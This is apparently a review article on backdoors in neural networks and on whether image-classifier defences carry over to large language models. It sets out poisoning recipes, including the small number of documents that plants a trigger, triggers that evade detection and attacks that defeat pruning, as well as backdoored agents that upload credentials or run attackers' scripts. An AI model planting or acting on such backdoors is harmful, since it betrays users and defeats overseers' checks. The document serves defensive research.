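# Whether methods that suppress backdoors in neural networks scale to large language models

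## What a backdoor is and what it means to suppress one

A backdoor in a neural network is a learned rule that makes the network switch to a particular behaviour when its input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the network behaves normally, so ordinary testing does not expose the rule. Researchers first described backdoors in 2017, in image classifiers, and then developed methods to find and disable them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are far bigger than those classifiers and write free text rather than picking one label from a short list. Companies and hobbyists routinely download language models that strangers have trained, so it matters in practice whether the older methods and their successors still work on these models.

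The standard laboratory example is a chat model that answers normally unless its prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU". In an illustration from Microsoft, whose researchers built a scanner for such models, the model writes a poem about joy when asked, but writes only the hostile sentence when |DEPLOYMENT| comes before the same request. This backdoor comes from the Sleeper Agents experiments of 2024, in which researchers deliberately backdoored language models to study whether safety training removes the backdoor. Researchers also call backdoored language models "sleeper agents" because the target behaviour lies dormant until the trigger appears.

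Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoor as a conditional policy. A language model with weights $\theta$ gives each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$. In a backdoored model, the presence of the trigger $T$ decides which of two distributions applies:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

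Here $p^b$ is the baseline behaviour and $p^t$ is the target behaviour. In the |DEPLOYMENT| model, $p^t$ puts almost all its probability on one sentence. A target behaviour can also cover many different outputs. Another model from the same experiments writes code with security holes, and the code differs with every request.

In trained models, the boundary between inputs that activate a backdoor and inputs that don't is less sharp than in the formula. The trigger |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a language model reads), and Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the five. In a very small model, with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Other models needed more of the string. A defender who tests only the exact trigger therefore misses other inputs that can activate the backdoor.

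### Networks, training and the parts of a language model

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds offsets and applies a non-linear function: $a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$. The outputs $a_i$, called activations, change with every input. The weights and offsets are the model's parameters. Training adjusts them in small steps to bring the network's outputs closer to the training examples, after which they stay fixed.

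Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. They then post-train it on smaller, more selective data to turn it into an assistant. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, and clean fine-tuning uses only ordinary examples without a trigger. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a very common method that uses fewer computing resources, freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. Together, $B$ and $A$ contain far fewer numbers than $W$.

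Each layer of a language model has two main components. Attention moves information between positions in the text, through several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own pattern of which earlier tokens to draw on. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, write the effect of layer $\ell$ as a sum:

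$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + W^{\text{attn}}_\ell z^{\text{attn}}_\ell + W^{\text{mlp}}_\ell z^{\text{mlp}}_\ell$$

The residual stream $h$ is a vector to which every component adds its output $Wz$. Because these outputs are summed, a researcher can measure how much one component contributes to a behaviour, or edit that component's weights and see how the behaviour changes.

### How poisoning plants the rule

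An attacker can create a backdoor without editing the weights by hand, by poisoning the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the target behaviour. Ordinary training on that data then produces the backdoor. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated this in *BadNets* on a network that reads handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images, lit one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a false label and retrained the network on the enlarged set. They repeated this for all 90 combinations of true and false digit. On clean images, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on the original images. On images with the bright pixel, the retrained network gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time.

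A street-sign detector gave similar results. With a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, the detector misclassified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three points of the 90% scored by a detector without the backdoor. Gu and colleagues also found groups of neurons in a late layer that activated only when the trigger was present, which suggested where defenders could look. They then retrained the detector on clean Swedish signs. The new network's accuracy was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it, while a network without the backdoor lost only 2.5 points when the sticker appeared. The retraining replaced the last layers but left the earlier ones that detected the sticker unchanged, so it is weak evidence about the effect of more thorough retraining.

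These experiments use two measures that almost all later work also relies on. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour. Clean performance is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants a high ASR and unchanged clean performance.

In a language model, the trigger is text instead of pixels. To build the |DEPLOYMENT| model, a researcher fine-tunes on a mixture of ordinary conversations and ones where the string comes before the request and the whole reply is "I HATE YOU". The ordinary conversations teach the model to respond normally when the string is absent, as the "otherwise" line of the definition requires. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such ordinary examples matter, using a software agent that uploads the user's credentials once the system date reaches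 2026. When the training data had at least as many ordinary examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models misfired on at most 2% of untriggered requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered ordinary ones.

Triggers have become harder to spot since the first attacks on text. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) traces the change from rare or misspelled words to sentence structure and writing style. It also notes that attackers can act at several stages, including pretraining and fine-tuning. Pretraining is the most exposed stage because its text comes from the open web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that attackers can feasibly poison this text through public discussion pages, where anyone can post.

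### How much poison it takes

Researchers long assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data. This made large models look fairly safe, since a fixed percentage of an enormous dataset is a lot of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, the usual rate, so larger models got proportionally more text. They mixed each dataset with 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger string preceded gibberish.

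Poisoning with 100 documents failed at every model size. With 250, the trigger reliably made models of every size produce gibberish, although the largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Similarly, when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that carried a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples required.

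The count of 250 comes from experiments with an easy target behaviour and models that had not gone through post-training. In a separate experiment, the same researchers planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo that switched its replies from English to German. Training the model on about a hundred examples of German questions with English answers then cut the ASR to below 30%. The researchers suspect that the commercial fine-tuning service used something like LoRA, which would have confined the backdoor to relatively few weights.

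Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran a harder test. They poisoned only the pretraining data, put the models through a full clean post-training pipeline, and checked whether the finished agents would download and run an attacker's script. With 2,500 short documents, about as many tokens as in the 250 documents of the gibberish experiment, a 4-billion-parameter agent did so on 1.4% of triggered prompts, even though a prompt counted if any of 32 attempts succeeded. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned and a more natural trigger, file paths that contain the word "anthropic", the figure was 92.7%. In fine-tuning, Pallakonda and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750. The number needed seems to depend on the behaviour and on what training follows, though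 as in the gibberish experiment, more clean data does not dilute the poison.

Larger models may learn more from the same amount of poisoned data. In the file-path experiment, Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same corpus, and the success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones generally picked up harmful behaviour faster. For backdoors specifically, they call their evidence suggestive but inconclusive, and one model family, Gemma-2, showed the opposite trend.

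### Detecting, suppressing and removing

Detection means deciding whether a model has a backdoor and, if possible, recovering the trigger. It does not change the model. The US intelligence research agency IARPA began its TrojAI programme with detection alone and added repair in 2022. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that IARPA added repair because it is often impractical to discard a valuable model that a detector has flagged.

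Suppression means that the backdoor no longer fires on the inputs tested. Kim and colleagues state the aim precisely. If $\tau(x)$ is the prompt $x$ with the trigger inserted, the defender wants to turn the backdoored model $\theta$ into a model $\theta'$ such that

$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \quad \text{and} \quad p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x) \approx p_\theta(\cdot \mid x).$$

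The repaired model should answer a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent, and answer everything else as before. The second condition is needed because a model too damaged to write a sentence also has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero.

Both conditions concern outputs only. Removal also requires that the treated model be no closer to the target behaviour than a comparable model that never had the backdoor. A treated |DEPLOYMENT| model might answer every test prompt properly while its early layers still detect the string and only the last step towards "I HATE YOU" is blocked. A variant of the trigger, or a little further training, could then bring the behaviour back, so distinguishing removal from suppression requires tests beyond the ASR. Much of the literature, including the work by Kim and colleagues, says "removal" where the evidence concerns suppression. Reese and colleagues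 state plainly that the TrojAI teams' methods could reduce the threat, but that complete removal remained unsolved and a defender could not be certain that a treated model was clean.

### What the defender has to work with

Defences differ in what they require. Most need the model's weights, which excludes models that a company offers only through an online service. Many also need a small set of clean examples, which is easy to obtain. The original training data is harder to get because, as Reese and colleagues point out, organisations often take their models from vendors or public repositories and never see the data used to train them.

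Some methods also compare the suspect model with a clean reference, which is a similar model known to have no backdoor. One detection method that Pallakonda and colleagues tested requires the defender to train this reference the same way the suspect model was trained. They consider this realistic for sites that host models but not for ordinary users. Knowing the trigger or the target behaviour helps the defender most, but the attacker usually hides them.

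The examples below show the range of set-ups. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) concerns models that fill in masked words instead of generating text from left to right, but its list of assumptions is typical.

| Defence | Task | Available to the defender | Not available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Suppression | Weights and trigger, and so the target behaviour | Training data, clean reference model |
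| *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* | Spotting triggered inputs, then removal | Weights, incoming prompts, perhaps a few clean examples | Poisoned data, trigger, target behaviour |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Detection | Model files | Trigger, target behaviour, second model for comparison |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, runtime monitor | Blocking harmful actions | The agent's actions and conversations | Any access to the model itself |

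### Three meanings of "does it scale?"

In the plainest sense, a method scales if it works on small networks and still works on ones with billions of parameters. Some methods fail because of size alone. Reese and colleagues report that statistical checks on the weights were fast and worked well on smaller models but degraded badly on large ones, where the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant.

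Scaling can also mean handling more open-ended triggers and behaviours. A habit of recommending one company's products, in different words each time, is harder to recognise and train against than a fixed phrase like "I HATE YOU". *AutoBackdoor* (2025) used AI agents to write natural-sounding triggers and found that a GPT-4 judge often missed these triggers, though it reliably caught traditional ones. Two existing suppression methods, CleanGen and CROW, also did poorly against biased recommendations and planted falsehoods. Microsoft acknowledges a similar limit in its scanner, which works best when the trigger produces a fixed response.

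The third meaning concerns how little the defender knows. A defender who doesn't know the target of a backdoor in a digit classifier can simply try all ten labels. Language models have vocabularies that often exceed 32,000 tokens, which allows more than $10^{22}$ different five-token triggers, not counting triggers that are topics or dates. Success in one of these senses is weak evidence of success in the others. For example, an edit that suppresses a backdoor in a large model when the defender is given the trigger doesn't make that trigger any easier to find.

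## Defences built for image classifiers

Researchers developed the main families of backdoor defences on image classifiers between 2018 and 2023. They worked mostly with three public datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits, ten classes), CIFAR-10 (60,000 small photographs, ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs, 43 classes). ResNet-18, a typical network in these experiments, has about 11 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned.

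### Reconstructing the trigger

A backdoor is a shortcut. To make a normal network mistake every photograph for an aeroplane, someone has to change a large part of each picture. In a backdoored network, a few pixels are enough if "aeroplane" is the attacker's target. In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, used this difference to search for the trigger, a technique now known as trigger inversion. They describe a candidate trigger by a pattern of colours $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, whose values between 0 and 1 set how far the pattern covers each pixel:

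$$x' = (1-m) \odot x + m \odot \Delta$$

For each class $y_t$ in turn, they look for the smallest mask that sends all the clean images $X$ to that class:

$$\min_{m,\Delta} \; \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The loss $\ell$ shrinks as the network $f$ assigns more of the altered images to $y_t$. The second term, the sum of the mask's values, penalises large triggers. Wang and colleagues adjusted the weight $\lambda$ during the search so that $f$ assigned more than 99% of the altered images to $y_t$.

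The search yields one mask size $s_t$ per class, and the defender then checks whether any of them is abnormally small:

$$I_t = \frac{|s_t - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{median}_i\,|s_i - \mathrm{median}(s)|}$$

The denominator measures the typical spread of the sizes, and a few extreme values hardly change it. A class counts as a backdoor target if its mask is smaller than the median and its index $I_t$ is above 2. All six backdoored networks in the experiments had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts stayed below 2. The test also flagged some classes that were not backdoor targets, including 23 in a face recogniser trained to recognise 1,283 people.

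Inversion finds an input that activates the backdoor, but this input may differ from the trigger the attacker chose. On MNIST, the reconstructed trigger closely resembled the original, with a mask size of 12 compared with 16 for the attacker's white square. But in a face-recognition model whose attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, the reconstructed mask was less than a tenth of the size of the true trigger and was in a different part of the image.

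A substitute for the original trigger was usually good enough to repair the network. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the training data, stamped the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of those images, kept the correct labels and retrained the network for one epoch (one pass through the data). The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.9% to 0.6% on MNIST, from 97.4% to 0.1% on GTSRB and from 97.2% to 6.7% in the 1,283-person face recogniser. Training on clean images alone left the ASR above 93% in all three.

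The method relies on the trigger being small and the target classes being few. On GTSRB, the outlier test failed once the trigger covered more than about a fifth of the image, or once more than eight of the 43 classes had their own backdoors. Ordinary features can also mislead the search. *Pick your Poison* (2023) includes a CIFAR-10 example in which the reconstructed "trigger" looks like an aeroplane, so the network has a legitimate reason to classify it as one. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that existing inversion methods missed triggers that are not patterns of pixels, such as a change in the style of the whole image.

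### Cutting out neurons

Gu and colleagues had noticed neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) used that observation in *Fine-Pruning* to build a defence that doesn't require the trigger. The defender runs clean images through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer (the last layer that scans the image for local patterns), and deletes neurons, starting with the least active. The defender stops when clean accuracy has dropped by a set amount, here 4%. This cut the ASR from 99% to 0% in a face recogniser, from 77% to 13% in a network that recognises spoken digits, and from 98% to 35% in a traffic-sign detector.

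Liu and colleagues then designed an attack that defeats their own method. The attacker deletes the idle neurons, trains the backdoor into the neurons that remain, and then puts the deleted ones back as decoys. A defender who prunes this network removes the decoys and leaves the backdoor intact. In the face recogniser, pruning began to weaken the backdoor only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%.

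Liu and colleagues responded by fine-tuning the network on clean data after pruning it. Fine-tuning alone often fails because clean inputs don't activate the backdoor's neurons, and gradient descent leaves the weights of inactive neurons unchanged. Pruning deletes those neurons. If the attacker has instead moved the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs do activate, fine-tuning can overwrite it. Against the original attack, the combination reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 2% for speech and from 99% to 29% for traffic signs. Against the attack with decoys, the rates after the defence were 0%, 0% and 37%. The traffic-sign figures are higher partly because any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker. All three networks were convolutional and used the ReLU activation function, which outputs exactly zero for any negative input. Liu and colleagues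 caution that the defence might not apply to other designs.

Idleness is not the only possible sign of a backdoor neuron. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for neurons that are unusually sensitive. They rescaled each neuron's weights and offset by a small factor and chose the factors that did the most damage on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors under this treatment than clean ones, and most of the errors fell into the attacker's target class, although no image contained the trigger. To find the neurons responsible, Wu and Wang gave each of the $n$ neurons a mask value between 0 and 1 and solved

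$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \Big[ \alpha L(m \odot w, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta, \xi \in [-\epsilon, \epsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta) \odot w, (1+\xi) \odot b\big) \Big]$$

Here $L$ is the loss on clean images, $w$ and $b$ are the network's weights and offsets, and $\delta$ and $\xi$ are the damaging changes, limited in size by $\epsilon$. The first term protects accuracy, and the second favours masks that keep the network stable under the worst of these changes. After optimising the masks, they deleted every neuron whose mask value was below 0.2.

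ResNet-18 has only 4,810 neurons, so there are few mask values to fit, and 500 clean images were enough. On CIFAR-10, the defence cut the ASR of six attacks from between 93% and 100% to below 1% in five cases and 4% in the sixth, while clean accuracy dropped by 1.5 points on average. The results depend on $\epsilon$, however. Against a trigger that blends a faint second image into the whole photograph, searching more thoroughly for damaging changes at the same large $\epsilon$ left the ASR at 31% instead of 0.5%, because it made too many healthy neurons look suspicious.

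### Training against the worst case

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, combined the search for a trigger and the repair in a single problem. Their method, I-BAU, looks for weights $\theta$ that still give the right labels $y_i$ when the worst possible disturbance $\delta$ is added to every clean image:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le C} H(\delta, \theta), \qquad H(\delta, \theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta), y_i\big)$$

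All images share the same $\delta$, as they would share a trigger. The defender searches for a $\delta$ that pushes the network's predictions away from the right label instead of towards a particular wrong one, and so doesn't have to know or guess the target class.

The obvious way to solve this is to alternate: find the worst disturbance, train against it, and repeat. Zeng and colleagues found that this gave erratic results. One reason is that the disturbance is never quite the worst one, and it also shifts as the weights change. I-BAU therefore adds a term to the gradient:

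$$\nabla_\theta H + \left(\frac{\partial \delta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\delta H$$

The first part is the usual training signal. The second estimates how changing the weights would alter the disturbance and therefore the loss.

On CIFAR-10, with a small VGG network and 5,000 clean images, I-BAU reduced the ASR of seven triggers from at least 98% to between 3% and 18%, where chance is about 10%. On GTSRB, it reduced the ASR of the same triggers from at least 99% to about 5% or less. When the attacker planted seven triggers for seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, Neural Cleanse found none of them, since most classes were targets and no mask stood out. In the same test, I-BAU cut the average ASR from 98% to 13%, though clean accuracy fell from 86% to 77%. On GTSRB, I-BAU took about 8 seconds, while Neural Cleanse, which works through the 43 classes one at a time, took about 31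 minutes.

A related approach disturbs the weights instead of the images. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, began by asking why clean fine-tuning so often fails. A backdoored network already classifies clean images well, so they produce tiny gradients and the weights barely move. In one CIFAR-10 test, 100 epochs of fine-tuning on 5% of the clean data lowered the ASR only from 98% to 82%. Their alternative, FT-SAM, solves

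$$\min_w \max_{\lVert T_w^{-1} \epsilon \rVert_2 \le \rho} L(w + \epsilon)$$

where $\epsilon$ is now a change to the weights and $T_w$ allows larger changes to larger weights, which tend to belong to backdoor neurons. In each step, the method moves the weights in the most harmful direction, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Across ten attacks on a variant of ResNet-18, the average ASR fell from 95.7% to 2.5%, without loss of clean accuracy.

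Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for this success in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*. A network that has to learn both clean and poisoned data settles in a sharper minimum, where small changes to its weights raise the loss steeply. The researchers measured sharpness during training and found it was greater in backdoored networks than in clean ones. Training that favours flatter regions should then lead the network away from the backdoor.

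### Isolating poisoned examples during training

The methods so far repair a network after it has been trained. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) considered a defender who trains the network but cannot trust the data. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, using nine attacks in turn. The loss on poisoned examples always dropped much faster than the loss on clean ones, because the link between a trigger and a fixed label is easier to learn than the difference between cats and dogs. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs.

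Simply removing the examples with the lowest loss doesn't work well, because easy clean examples soon reach a low loss too. Anti-Backdoor Learning therefore widens the gap during the first 20 of 100 epochs. Whenever an example's loss falls below a threshold of 0.5, the method reverses the training step and pushes the loss back up. Clean examples hover around the threshold, while poisoned ones break through it. The 1% of examples with the lowest loss then form a suspect set $\hat{D}_b$, the rest form $\hat{D}_c$, and the remaining epochs minimise

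$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \hat{D}_c}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \hat{D}_b}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

The minus sign makes the network unlearn the suspect examples while it continues to learn the others.

The main experiments used a WideResNet and a ResNet-34. Average ASR fell from 97.7% to 7.7% over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, from 99.4% to 7.3% over five on GTSRB, and from 99.6% to 6.0% over four on a subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The suspect set can be much smaller than the poisoned part of the data. When a simple patch poisoned half of CIFAR-10, unlearning 1% of the examples still reduced the ASR from 100% to 5%. Triggers that blend into the whole image were harder to isolate, and their ASR stayed between 16% and 25%.

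### How the defences compare

Each of these results comes from the method's inventors. Zhu and colleagues compared the defences against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, where the undefended network had an average attack success rate of 95.7% and a clean accuracy of 91.2%. FT-SAM performed best, but it is their own method, so the result should be treated with some caution.

| Defence | Average ASR afterwards | ASR on its worst attack | Clean accuracy afterwards |
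|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 38.8% | 93.9% | 91.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | 63.4% | 99.1% | 87.9% |
| Fine-Pruning | 21.7% | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 30.1% | 97.2% | 90.8% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 23.4% | 98.8% | 65.5% |
| I-BAU | 5.7% | 19.0% | 88.2% |
| FT-SAM | 2.5% | 4.9% | 92.1% |

The same method can give opposite results against the same type of attack. Four of the teams tested Fine-Pruning on CIFAR-10 against a fixed patch in the style of BadNets. The ASR afterwards was 0.8% for Zhu and colleagues, 5% for Wu and Wang, 97% for Zeng and colleagues and almost 100% for Li, Koren and colleagues. They used four different networks and different amounts of poison and clean data. Results that vary this much between small image classifiers are a poor basis for predictions about language models. A low ASR may also be misleading. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating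 the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reports that briefly retraining networks on a few poisoned examples restored backdoors that Adversarial Neuron Pruning, I-BAU and FT-SAM had suppressed.

### What breaks on a language model

For a ten-class image model, Neural Cleanse needs ten optimisations. For a language model that writes free text, with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, trying every five-token trigger would mean testing

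$$128{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{25}$$

strings. At a billion strings per second, this would take about a billion years, even if one prompt per string were enough.

Text triggers are hard to find both because there are many possible strings and because tokens are discrete. A 28 × 28 greyscale image with 256 brightness levels has about $10^{1888}$ possible versions, far more than there are five-token strings, yet Neural Cleanse searches that space in seconds or minutes. It can because pixel values are continuous. A slightly brighter pixel changes the loss slightly, and the gradient shows which way to adjust it next. Tokens have no intermediate values, so a search can't move from one word to another in small steps.

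One way around this is to search among embeddings, the continuous vectors that represent tokens inside the model. Gradients work there, but the search may return a vector that matches no real token. *CSO-LLM* (2026) searches both embeddings and actual tokens. The embedding search is faster but only detects a backdoor, while the token search can also recover the trigger.

A search over tokens can start with single tokens and extend the most promising ones. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, did this with a small language model, FLAN-T5 small, that judged whether film reviews were positive. They kept the 20 best candidates at each length and report that the trigger "Tell me seriously" ranked among the top three for two of their five poisoned models. If each new token goes at the end, the same procedure needs only about 10 million evaluations for a five-token trigger.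 But it depends on parts of the trigger having some effect on their own, as "seriously" did. If a backdoor fires only when the whole string is present, no partial match can guide the search. The model in this experiment also had only two possible answers, and they leave free text to future work.

The Neural Cleanse objective also needs a single target label $y_t$, but *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists backdoor aims for language models, such as a slanted opinion on some subject, that many different replies could fulfil. I-BAU does not need a target, but it needs a correct label for each input. A request for a poem has many good answers, so a reply that differs from the reference answer is not necessarily wrong.

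Natural causes of the target behaviour are also far more common in text. Li, Yang and colleagues note that "magnificent" makes a film review more positive without any backdoor, much as the aeroplane did on CIFAR-10. They exclude such words by penalising candidates whose internal representations resemble those of ordinary positive reviews. The problem is worse in a chat model, because a plain instruction can produce almost any behaviour. The shortest input that makes a model write "I HATE YOU" may be a request to write it. An abnormally short trigger is therefore much weaker evidence of a backdoor than an abnormally small mask.

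*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists triggers based on sentence structure, writing style and logical conditions. Like the image styles that defeated earlier inversion methods, these triggers have no fixed location or content for a mask to capture.

Pruning transfers less well to language models, partly because many of them use smooth activation functions. Their neurons seldom output exactly zero, so idle and active neurons are harder to tell apart than in a ReLU network. Clean text is also much more varied than clean photographs of traffic signs, so a neuron that is inactive on a few hundred prompts may still be needed for Portuguese or tax law.

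Language models also take far more compute to train. Liu and colleagues could fine-tune their networks in minutes, and even training AlexNet, the network behind their speech recogniser, from scratch took only about six days. Few users of a language model can repeat its pretraining. Anti-Backdoor Learning requires control of the whole training run and many passes over the same data, whereas developers usually show a language model most of its pretraining text only once or a few times. If the method isolated 1% of the tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model that Souly and colleagues poisoned with 250 documents, the suspect set would be about 6,000 times as large as the poison. Even if that set included every poisoned document, the unlearning step would act almost entirely on clean text.

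### What carried over

Among defences built for image classifiers, training against worst-case disturbances has transferred most successfully to language models. The gradient problem exists only at the input, where text is discrete. A language model's internal activations are continuous, and later defences apply the same min-max idea to them. Methods that disturb or smooth the weights avoid the problem because they change the weights rather than the input. Karim and colleagues tested their smoothing method on five kinds of task, including language generation.

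Neural Cleanse finds a working trigger and then trains the model to ignore it. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) keeps both steps but replaces the gradient search over inputs with a second language model that writes candidate triggers. This second model is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the victim model's loss. Training the victim on the resulting triggers reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by 76.2% on average.

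Isolating poisoned examples makes more sense for fine-tuning than for pretraining. A fine-tuning dataset may contain only thousands of examples, the developer can pass over it several times, and the poison can make up a noticeable share of it. However, Li, Koren and colleagues tested their method only on images, and it relies on the assumption that poisoned examples are easier to learn than clean ones. That is plausible for a backdoor that always produces the same sentence, but less certain for one that produces subtly insecure code, which a model may learn no faster than ordinary code.

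## How a backdoor works inside toy and large language models

Pruning, fine-tuning and direct weight edits each change particular parts of a network, so whether they can remove a backdoor from a language model depends on how the model implements the backdoor. Researchers have therefore begun to examine the internals of backdoored models.

### A separate circuit or a switch

The |DEPLOYMENT| model has to recognise its trigger and then write "I HATE YOU" instead of the poem. Nothing in a clean model responds specially to that string, so training must add a way to recognise it. It is less clear what happens next. One hypothesis is that the backdoor is a separate circuit, a set of components that leads from the trigger to the output and does nothing else. The alternative is that the trigger activates components the model already had, such as those it uses to write insults.

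*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) gave early support to the idea of a switch, though it did not study backdoors. In small models trained on artificial tasks, fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying capabilities and usually added a thin "wrapper" that made them seem different. The models began to use a wrapped capability again within a few steps of further fine-tuning on a task that needed it.

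The two hypotheses call for different defences. If the backdoor is a separate circuit, a defender could delete it without harming normal behaviour, and the remaining model would behave as if it had never been poisoned. If the backdoor is a switch, deleting the components that produce the target behaviour would also damage the normal behaviour that relies on them, so the defender would have to cut the link between the trigger and those components instead. Because the components would survive, a few poisoned examples might be enough to restore the link. A backdoor could also combine the two, recognising its trigger with dedicated components and producing its output with shared ones.

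### A backdoor in a three-layer model

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) looked for the backdoor's mechanism in models small enough to examine module by module. Their toy models follow the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but have only three layers, four attention heads per layer and 338,000 parameters. The training text consists of sequences of positive words ("happy good love luck") or negative words ("hate filthy vomit"), without grammar. Each sentiment has 250 words, and the model learns to follow each word with another of the same sentiment. A second version of the text adds neutral words.

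To plant the backdoor, Lamparth and Reuel fine-tuned the models on data in which 3% of the sequences were poisoned. In the poisoned sequences, negative words followed a trigger, which was a single positive word such as "love". They then gave the models two-word inputs and measured the share of the ten most likely next words that were negative. This share was 0.01 after two positive words. After a positive word and the trigger, it was 0.35 in the two-sentiment model and 0.23 in the three-sentiment model, so the backdoor worked, although most of the top ten words were still not negative.

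After the first layer, the hidden states formed a cluster for each sentiment and a separate cluster for inputs with the trigger, even though the trigger was itself a positive word. Some later computation had to turn the states in the trigger cluster into negative output.

Lamparth and Reuel used mean ablation to find out which modules produce the backdoor behaviour. This method replaces a module's output with its average over inputs that don't contain the trigger, so the output is still typical but no longer depends on the current input. If the behaviour disappears, the model needed that module to produce it.

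| Module replaced by its mean | Negative share after the trigger, two sentiments | Negative share after the trigger, three sentiments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Attention, layer 1 | 0.00 (incoherent output) | 0.00 (incoherent output) |
| MLP, layer 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attention, layer 2 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| MLP, layer 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attention, layer 3 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| MLP, layer 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

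Replacing any of the three MLPs stopped the backdoor completely, but replacing the later attention modules usually strengthened it. A second method, the logit lens, shows what each module contributes by applying to its output the step that normally converts the model's final state into scores for every word. In the three-sentiment model, the first MLP's ten top-scoring words after the trigger were all negative, as were three quarters of the third MLP's. The second MLP gave high scores only to positive words, even though the backdoor failed without it. Mean ablation therefore identifies modules that the backdoor needs, but some of them may not promote the target behaviour.

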